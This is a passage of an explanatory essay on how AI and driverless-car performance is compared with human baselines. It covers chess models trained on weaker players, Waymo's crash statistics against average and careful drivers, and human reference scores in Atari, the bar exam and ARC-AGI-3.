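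The other case is a group of specialists. Each plays perfectly in one kind of position and at random in all the others. In any position, one specialist votes for the right move and the others spread their votes evenly, so the right move gets the most votes. The model beats every specialist if the test includes at least two kinds of position.

These proofs assume unlimited data, a model that can represent any set of probabilities, experts who all face the same situations equally often, and test situations that also occur in training. In chess, the last assumption fails early in the game, since most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data. The data contains only one player's move for each of these positions, so the model has to combine moves from positions it treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that it can do this. In a map of the model's internal representations,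 positions with similar winning chances tend to lie close together.

The proofs also score each choice separately, but in many tasks one error spoils everything after it. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) analyses teachers whose mistakes persist, and tests the analysis on addition problems. Its theory predicts that such mistakes can contaminate whole examples and harm a model that learns only from recorded answers. Chess may be a favourable case for transcendence because a player can recover from many mistakes.

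### The chess experiment

Zhang and Malach, two of the paper's researchers, took the idea from an earlier program called Maia. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia as a set of models, each of which predicts, without searching ahead, the moves of players in one narrow rating band. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the version for players rated around 1100 had reached a rating of 1487 on Lichess, an online chess site. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing this version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose mistakes tend to average out.

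To test the effect directly, Zhang and colleagues used about a billion Lichess games from 2023 to train three models, called ChessFormers. They limited the training games to players rated up to 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. Each model had 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned by behavioural cloning from the written record of the moves. The models were not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. They also had no ranking of the games, which T-REX, the ranking method tested on Atari games, requires.

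Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at each of three strength levels. Zhang and colleagues had rated these levels at about 1552, 1842 and 2142 by playing them against Maia on Lichess. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The temperatures ranged from 0.001, which is almost deterministic, to 1.5, which makes the model more random than its training data.

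| Highest player rating in training | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 | Stronger than all its players? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | around 1450 to 1500 | yes |
| 1300 | around 1500 | yes |
| 1500 | similar to its players | no |

The paper gives the first model's rating as "around 1500" in one place and about 1450 in another. Even the lower figure is 450 points above the limit. Under the standard rating formula, a player with that advantage has an expected score of about 93%, counting a draw as half a win. The models exceeded their limits only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

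To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues also analysed 100 games that the 1000-limit model played against the weakest Stockfish. At each of the model's turns, they used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after the move it chose at temperature 0.001 and after each of 100 moves sampled at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, but the gain was uneven and exceeded 5 percentage points in some positions. The lower-temperature move was Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% for moves sampled at temperature 1. These results fit the idea that the vote helps most where a minority of players would blunder.

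Two smaller tests give less support. In a simulation with five artificial experts, a model beat the best expert when the experts differed widely and the temperature was low. Language models also answered reading questions better at low temperatures, but nobody tested the people who wrote their training text, so this result shows only that a low temperature helps.

### Why the 1500 model did not surpass its players

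Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. The vote removes the random mistakes but leaves the weaknesses that the players share.

As evidence, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. Variety was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in those of players rated up to 1500, which fits their explanation. But the measure covers mainly openings and endgames, because few other positions recur. It also doesn't distinguish useful variety from harmful variety. If 60% of players fall into a trap and 40% avoid it, their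 moves are varied, but the blunder still wins the vote.

The models' own limitations could also explain the result. All three finished at around 1500, as we would expect if a 50-million-parameter model that isn't given the board position reaches its limit there, whichever players' games it trains on. The Maia models give this explanation some support. Anderson and colleagues report that all nine, including the version for players rated around 1900, play above the level of their training games. If so, players well above 1500 still make enough individual mistakes for a vote to help. However, the two experiments differ in several ways, since Maia is given the board position and each version trains on games from a narrow band of players. Training a larger model on the same games as the 1500 model would help distinguish between the explanations.

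A vote also requires the model to blend the players together. But if the first 20 moves of a game show that White is weak, a model that predicts well should expect more weak moves from White. *CHSM8* (2026) asked a chess model to play like each of ten leading players and compared its choices with moves from 1,398 games it had not seen. For all ten, the model matched the player's moves better when given the correct name than when given a wrong one. A model that can tell players apart in this way could represent one person's habits, including the mistakes, instead of the consensus of everyone in its data.

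### Denoising, selection and generalisation

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass the people it learned from. In *skill denoising*, the model removes their scattered errors. In *skill selection*, it answers each question as the people who know that subject would. In *skill generalisation*, it combines different people's knowledge to answer a question that none of them could.

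Selection can work without a low temperature, because people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers every legal question correctly and every cryptography question wrongly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of both. If the lawyer writes 90% of the training text about law and the cryptographer writes 90% of the text about cryptography, a model that imitates the text scores 90%. If they each write half of the text on both subjects, the model scores 50%, the same as either person.

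For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the imitator can transcend only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0.

Here r is an expert's expected score on a question, g is the expert's share of the training text on that question, and E is the average over the test questions. The better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it, but this is not sufficient. If the lawyer knows more about both subjects and writes more about both, the condition holds, but mixing in the cryptographer's answers makes the model worse than the lawyer.

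The experiments used a network of about 54,500 invented facts about 25,000 fictional people, places and other things, so the models could not already have been trained on them. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about these facts.

**Denoising.** Each expert knew a random share of the facts and had a wrong belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. The correct answer was usually still the most common one, because the experts' wrong answers were scattered among many alternatives. At temperature 1, the model did about as well as a single expert.

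**Selection.** Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas, gave the experts different specialities, and varied how strictly the experts kept to their specialities. At the strictest setting, an expert who was right about 30% of an area wrote about 30% of its facts. At the loosest setting tested, the same expert wrote about 44% of them and so passed on more errors. The model's accuracy rose with strictness. With enough experts, it was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

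In the generalisation test, the model had to answer questions such as which award a film's screenwriter had received, when one expert knew the screenwriter and another knew the award. It had been trained on 80,000 similar two-step facts for which a single expert knew both parts. It got 34% of the new combinations right, or 37% when the training text had more varied wording, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. These scores were low even though the model could recall nearly all the individual facts. Accuracy rose above 60% when it could first write down the intermediate answer, in this case the screenwriter's name. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into selection, since some expert knows the answer to each step.

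The theory suggests that a model will learn to combine facts when doing so is simpler than memorising the two-step examples. Combining is simpler only when the examples outnumber the facts by a margin that reflects how hard the facts are to combine. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so the low score suggests that either this margin is large or real models are less biased toward simple solutions than the theory assumes.

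The experts here are all simulated, and the researchers chose their errors and specialities. The results show that each mechanism can work, but they don't measure how much of a real language model's ability comes from it. The taxonomy also leaves out what Abreu and colleagues call *skill discovery*, so it doesn't explain how a model might learn something that cannot be pieced together from what its teachers know.

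### Is this superhuman?

The 1000-limit model is superhuman relative to the players it learned from, since its rating is higher than all of theirs, but it is ordinary relative to chess players in general. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, put the average player at around 1500, which places the model near the middle of the wider population. Its expected score against the Stockfish level rated 1842 is only about 9% to 12%, and plenty of people are stronger than that level. It is accurate to call the model "stronger than every player in its training data" but not "superhuman at chess", because readers will reasonably take the second phrase to mean stronger than the best humans.

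Transcendence also does not measure how strong a model is. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* trains models of up to 270 million parameters on 10 million games whose moves Stockfish 16 had evaluated. A model that copied Stockfish almost perfectly would beat any human but would not transcend Stockfish. A model could also transcend a group of beginners and still lose to an average club player.

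If champions' errors are mostly individual lapses, a vote could in principle let a model of their games beat all of them, but not if the champions share the same blind spots. The experiment tested neither case. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not devise.

Selection can more reasonably be called superhuman, but only in breadth. A model that matches the best lawyer on law and the best cryptographer on cryptography Pareto dominates both. It may outperform every living person on a test that covers enough subjects, but it would answer a purely legal question no better than the lawyer.

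Denoising also leaves open whether the model is stronger than the players as a group. Zhang and Malach explain the vote by imagining a person who has never played chess facing a 1400-rated opponent in an auditorium full of 1000-rated players. The novice plays whichever move the audience shouts loudest, and gives the opponent a hard game. If the model's strength comes from approximating such a vote, the players it learned from should play about as well as the model when they choose moves this way.

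## Driving: safer than the average driver or than a careful one

A driverless car can crash less often per mile than people do on average and still be more dangerous than most drivers. Regulators therefore have to decide which human driver a car must match before they let it onto the road. Most published comparisons use the average driver, mainly because nobody has good enough data to calculate a careful driver's crash rate.

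### What goes into an average crash rate

The usual human benchmark is the number of crashed vehicles per mile driven. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, explains why the benchmark should count vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, and people drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a Waymo car hits someone else's car, the company counts only its own car, so it should compare its rate with the 3.3. If it used the 1.9, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as people do would look nearly 80% worse.

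The count of crashes by human drivers is also incomplete. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. If so, the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one. Driverless-car companies, by contrast, had to tell NHTSA about any physical contact until June 2025, including scrapes that an ordinary driver wouldn't report.

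The average also combines very different drivers and roads. It includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Police often record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober, which is needed to calculate a crash rate for sober drivers. Dense city streets have more crashes than quiet ones. Waymo's benchmark for human injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a system with a rate of 3 would be better than the average driver in San Francisco but worse in Phoenix.

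### An invented example

Suppose 100 people each drive a million miles. Ninety of them are careful and have one crash each. The other ten often drive drunk or distracted and have 31 crashes each. Together they have 400 crashes in 100 million miles, an average of 4 per million, although the typical driver's rate is 1. As in the earlier examples of skewed costs, a few people raise the mean far above the typical result.

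A company now offers a driverless system that has 2 crashes per million miles. The company can truthfully say that its system crashes half as often as the average driver. But the system also crashes twice as often as nine out of ten drivers, so its effect on road safety depends on who uses it.

| Who switches to the system | Crashes on careful drivers' trips | Crashes on risky drivers' trips | Total |
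|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Everybody | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Only the careful drivers | 180 | 310 | 490 |
| Only the risky drivers | 90 | 20 | 110 |

If only careful people switch to the system, crashes rise by more than a fifth, even though the system is much safer than the average driver.

### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's researchers have published a series of comparisons with human benchmarks. The newest peer-reviewed one, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The researchers matched the human data to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations, and sorted the crashes into eleven types. *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* (Harvey, 2025) reports the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries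 and 96% fewer intersection crashes.

Waymo now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The ranges in the next table are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the crash counts, treating the expected human figure as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
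|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

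These comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, but doesn't do so for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Human drivers therefore probably look slightly safer than they are on those two measures. Waymo also weights the human data towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because the available human mileage data are annual averages.

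The figures count crashes regardless of fault. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 report by an Arizona news site, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them and drove off. Front-to-rear collisions may have fallen least because they include crashes in which the Waymo car was hit from behind. Even a perfectly careful driver can't prevent all of these, so the front-to-rear figure is a weaker measure of driving skill than the intersection figure.

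Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles. On city streets, human drivers are involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, which is only about six in 271 million miles.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The paper had not yet passed peer review when IIHS released it in July 2026, and it relied on Waymo's published mileage figures because no national rule requires companies to report mileage in the US.

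They read the descriptions of the driverless cars' incidents instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. For each incident, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company logo. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", and counted "maybe" as "yes" to avoid favouring the cars. On this basis, Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

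Their counts also show how much depends on the definition of a crash.

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that companies reported on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row compares all Waymo collisions, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to the police, so it is unfair to Waymo. The other two rows depend on human judgement, but Waymo does much better in both.

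For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's 82%. Part of the reduction comes from having fewer people to injure, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether the car is occupied, fell by about as much.

The two analyses differ more for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues calculate that human drivers there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's choice makes sense for measuring the effect of its taxis on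 those streets, but it also makes the human standard much easier to beat. With the wider area as the benchmark, Waymo's overall crash rate in San Francisco was only 35% lower than that of human drivers.

In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but this figure is almost meaningless because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

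Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used a different reference population, people driving for Uber in San Francisco. They found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than these drivers, while self-driving cars with a safety driver crashed at about the same rate.

This evidence is of little use for judging other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead, so it can include every company that reports crashes, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people.

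### Insurance claims and newer cars

The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison that uses liability claims instead of police reports. People file these claims when they believe the insured driver owes them money, so the claims reflect fault better than a count of all crashes. The study also compared Waymo with newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety features such as automatic braking.

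*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results for 25.3 million miles.

| Human reference group | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of newer vehicles | 86% | 90% |

If Waymo had 12% as many property-damage claims as all drivers and 14% as many as drivers of newer cars, then drivers of newer cars must have had about 14% fewer claims than average, and by the same calculation about 20% fewer injury claims. They are therefore a somewhat stricter standard, but using them changes the result very little. The group still includes drunk and distracted drivers, because it is defined only by the age of the car.

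### A driver who always pays attention

Waymo's rate of injury crashes is about 18% of the human average, which gives some idea of how it compares with careful drivers. Suppose careful people drive 90% of all miles. Their rate would be lower than Waymo's only if they had less than 16% of the injury crashes, leaving more than 84% for the riskiest 10% of miles. That seems unlikely, partly because careful drivers also get hit by other people. Waymo probably has fewer injury crashes than a typical careful driver on the same streets, but nobody has measured this directly. The case is weaker for all police-reportable crashes, because careful drivers would have a lower rate than Waymo if the riskiest 10% of miles accounted for more than 71% of them.

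Waymo (2020) evaluated its software on avoiding crashes, completing trips without a driver and following the rules of the road. To judge how well the software avoids crashes, Waymo later built NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. The model predicts when such a driver would react in a given situation and how they would brake or swerve.

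Waymo first reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, since a car that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights will start few fatal conflicts.

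The comparison with NIEON is more informative because both NIEON and the software have to respond to someone else's mistake. In results Waymo published in 2022, the software avoided 75% of a set of reconstructed fatal crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 62.5% and 84% for NIEON. The set was small, so the difference may come from very few crashes, and Waymo was testing its own product. Fatal crashes are also a biased sample of driving, because they exclude situations that people handled safely but the software might not.

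NIEON is always attentive, which no real person is, so in that respect it is a stricter standard than the typical driver. But it reacts like an ordinary attentive person, not like the best driver. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for NIEON because nobody knows how many miles people drive that attentively.

### The careful driver in law

UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. In dangerous situations, these systems must do at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could. The regulation's guidance models how this driver responds when another car cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

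If the car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the modelled driver brakes and by another 3.6 metres during braking. The modelled driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap is at least 10 metres when the other car begins to cut in. Under the guidance, the automated system must also avoid a collision if the gap is 12 metres, but a collision counts as unpreventable if the gap is 8 metres.

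To pass this kind of test, the system has to match the model in each situation, not only on average, just as Pareto dominance requires it to match a person on each cost feature. However, the test covers only the situations that its designers modelled.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses similar words without the numbers. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain is better with them than without them. The hypothetical system with 2 crashes per million miles would fail the first test, since careful drivers have 1. It would pass the second if everybody used it, but not if only careful drivers did.

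In June 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain. It planned to allow small pilot services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. How strict the law is in practice will depend on how the statement defines a careful and competent driver and what evidence it accepts.

### When to deploy

Some people argue that waiting for a much better system leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that compared deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that earlier deployment could prevent more harm. After the IIHS study appeared, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road-safety offices, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often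 than human* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' terrible record.

Whether deploying driverless cars early saves lives overall depends on how it affects the arrival of safer systems. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 deaths a year on some group of roads. A system available now would cause 90, and one available in ten years would cause 20. Deploying the first system immediately saves 10 lives a year, or 100 over the decade. But if its crashes turn the public against driverless cars and delay the better system by two years, the delay causes 2 × (90 − 20) = 140 additional deaths, more than the 100 lives saved by deploying early. If experience on the road brings the better system forward instead, the case for deploying early becomes stronger.

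This kind of backlash has followed two crashes, which Teoh and colleagues say damaged public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Later, a car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

The other objection concerns who bears the risk. A system slightly safer than the average driver protects people who would otherwise have travelled with a drunk driver, but it puts a careful driver who switches to it in more danger than before. Careful drivers can refuse to use it while they still have a choice. Pedestrians and cyclists can't choose which cars drive past them, but they benefit if the system replaces dangerous drivers. A comparison of crash rates per mile doesn't show whether it does, because that depends on who uses it.

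Teoh and colleagues add that robotaxis could reduce or reverse the benefit by increasing traffic. At Waymo's reported injury rate, more than five robotaxi miles would have to replace each human-driven mile before injury crashes increased, if nothing else changed. For a system only 10% safer than people, 12% more miles would be enough to increase them.

This dispute is difficult when a system is only marginally better than human drivers, and Waymo's current results are far better than that. The dispute matters more for a company with a new system or little public data. Waymo says it decides whether to release software by asking whether the car poses an "unreasonable risk", not whether it beats the human crash rate. It uses crash rates afterwards to check that judgement. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a car "safe".

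### Why crash rates can't show that a car beats every driver

Calling a driverless car uniformly superhuman would require comparing it with each individual driver, and individuals crash too rarely for that. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has a police-reported crash about once every 20 years. Ten years without a crash does little to distinguish this driver from one who is four times as safe, because the first has a 61% chance of such a record and the second has an 89% chance.

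Even a perfect record leaves a driver's true crash rate very uncertain. After 120,000 miles without a crash, a person's true rate could still be as high as 25 crashes per million miles at 95% confidence, six times the average. After 50 years without a crash, it could still be as high as 5 per million. To show a rate below Waymo's 1.28 per million, a person would have to drive about 2.3 million miles without a crash, which would take almost 200 years.

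Researchers can make the comparison stricter by grouping drivers, for example by the age of their cars, as the Swiss Re study did. With better mileage data, they could compare driverless cars with sober drivers or with people who have had no claims for ten years. Each group's average would still not show how safe its best drivers are. Some drivers may be safer than Waymo's cars, but researchers could not identify them from crash records.

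## Tests of AI: who stands for "human" in Atari, the bar exam and ARC-AGI-3

People crash too rarely for anyone to compare a driverless car with individual drivers. Games, exams and puzzles are easier to study because every attempt produces a score within hours. Even so, claims about AI performance on these tests have changed sharply when someone compared the same AI scores with those of a different group of people.

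### Atari: one professional tester

The usual way of comparing game-playing programs with people dates from 2015, when researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a program called DQN to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. Some of these games have scores in the tens and others in the tens of thousands. To put them on one scale, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, used the *human-normalised score*:

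(system's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

The random score is what a program gets by choosing its actions at random. A result of 0% therefore means the program did no better than chance, and 100% means it matched the human's score.

That human was one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played it about 20 times with the sound off, for up to five minutes each time. The tester's average score on each game became the human score. Mnih and colleagues treated 75% on this scale as human-level, and DQN reached it in 29 of the 49 games.

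In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) proposed using human world records as the reference instead. The next table applies the formula to three of DQN's scores, using first the tester's score and then the world record as the human reference.

| Game | Random | Tester | World record | DQN | DQN relative to tester | DQN relative to record |
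|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 21 | 18.9 | 132% | 95% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 864 | 401.2 | 1,327% | 46% |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 89,218,328 | 42,684 | 2,539% | 0.03% |

In Video Pinball, the tester beat random play by only 1,041 points, so dividing DQN's lead over random play by the tester's gives a very high percentage. If the tester had scored 10% more, DQN's result would have dropped from 2,539% to about 954%. In Pong, the winning margin can't exceed 21 points, so the record is not far above a good player's score and the choice of human matters much less.

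World records are also hard to compare with DQN's scores. A record is the best attempt by the best player, sometimes after hours of play, while DQN's score is an average over games of at most five minutes. Much of the gap in Video Pinball probably comes from playing time. Toromanoff and colleagues recommended dropping the usual time limit for programs, which would remove this difference. But a program's average would still be compared with a person's best, so a program could beat the record holder in most of the games they played and still average below the record.

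Toromanoff and colleagues found that the best programs of 2019 were far below the records in most games, and they doubted earlier claims of superhuman play. Programs then improved a great deal. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) beat the standard human score in all 57 games of an enlarged set. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reported a mean human-normalised score of about 10,000% but beat the world record in only 24 of the 57 games, so a very high mean does not show that a program outplays the best humans in most games.

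### The bar exam: the same score at four percentiles

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The model scored 298 out of 400 on the exam, the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) used the same score but compared it with different test takers.

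| Reference population | Percentile overall | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the February exam in Illinois | about 90th | – |
| Everyone who took a recent July exam | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam came from a comparison with people who took it in February. Many of them had failed it in the previous July, and those repeat takers score well below test takers in general.

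GPT-4's percentile is lower among people who passed than among all first-time takers because the comparison no longer includes people with low scores. If GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers, 38% of them did better. If 73% of first-time takers pass, including all of those who beat GPT-4, then 38/73, or 52%, of the people who passed did better than GPT-4, which puts it at the 48th percentile of that group.

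Martínez also questioned the grading of GPT-4's essays, so the essay percentiles are less certain than the overall ones. He reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice part.

Which of the four rows to use depends on the question, and none of them is the true percentile. GPT-4's score of 298 is above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam, so nobody needs a percentile to know that it would have passed. The last row is the most relevant for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, although it covers only exam answers and not legal work. Few people would think to make the comparison in the February row. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but anyone can repeat the exercise with a newer model's score.

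### ARC-AGI-3: the median of those who finished

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games, called environments, that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players see a grid of coloured cells and choose from a few actions, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal. The foundation defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so the test counts how many actions players need the first time they play each game. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) sets out the scoring.

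The foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and had ten people try each environment. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and uses the median person as the human baseline. If the number of people is even, it uses whichever of the middle two took more actions. According to ARC Prize's documentation, this makes third place the baseline whether four or five people finish.

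If the baseline person needed h actions and the system needed a, the system's score for that level is

(h / a)².

A system scores 25% on a level if it takes twice as many actions as the baseline person, 1% if it takes ten times as many, and zero if it doesn't complete the level.

ARC-AGI-3 gives more weight to later levels. In a game with five levels, the last contributes 5/15 of the score and the first 1/15. A system can score slightly more than 100% on a level by using fewer actions than the baseline, but its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. A system that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%.

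The baseline was originally the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median person in April 2026, and *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this reduces the influence of luck. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach. The change hardly mattered at the time, when the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, but it matters more for a system near the human level. If the second-best person needs 20% fewer actions than the median person, a system that exactly matches the median scores 100% under the new rule but would have scored 0.8², or 64%, under the old one.

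### What a score of 100% establishes

A system that scores 100% has completed every level of every environment, since any unfinished level would lower the highest score it could get. It has also used about as few actions as the baseline people, or fewer.

ARC Prize describes 100% as matching or beating the median person's efficiency on every level. This is slightly too strong, because extra credit on one level can make up for a poor result on another. Suppose a system earns the maximum of 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game. It then needs only 70% on the last level to score 100% for the game, and it can get this while using almost 20% more actions than the baseline. (The formula in the 2026 paper is more generous than its text, because it applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring and so allows 132% per level.)

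The baseline's difficulty depends on how many people finished. ARC Prize has released its data for the public environments, where 10 to 15 people tried each game, except one that 54 people tried. The next table applies the median rule to the last level of three of these games, assuming no ties.

| Environment | People who tried it | People who finished | Baseline person | People who beat the baseline |
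|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 6th | 5 of 10 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 4th | 3 of 12 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 2nd | 1 of 14 |

In the easiest of these games, a system that matches the baseline is average. In the hardest, it does at least as well as 13 of the 14 people, because 12 of them never finished. Calling the baseline "median human" is therefore misleading on hard levels, where the median person fails.

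The claim that people can solve 100% of the environments describes the participants as a group. ARC Prize kept an environment only if at least two people had solved it independently. Each participant tried about nine environments, so a system that solves all of them does something no participant had the chance to do. In the public environments, which are easier than the others, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

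A score of 100% doesn't show that a system beats the best people tested. Even if it did, a new person would have a 1 in 11 chance of beating the best of ten. The score also doesn't account for time or the amount of thinking. Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each game, while a program may reason between actions for as long as its operator will pay. Participants earned $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer actions, so some could probably have been more efficient if given a reason.

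ARC-AGI-3 covers only one kind of task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and that solving them all does not prove that a system is AGI.

### One model, two harnesses

A system's score may change with the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, but the human baseline stays the same. ARC Prize reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It requires a model to select what to write in its notes, and only those notes carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its own company's tools for managing memory. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, these tools preserve hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long histories.

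In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses on the 55 semi-private environments, which it uses for official scores. OpenAI's models have a setting for how much they reason before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
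| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter and the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person, ARC Prize's human baseline, on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but this result refuted that. With that large a margin, Astra would probably also score well against a stricter human baseline. ARC Prize compared it only with the median, so the result doesn't show how often Astra beat the best person.

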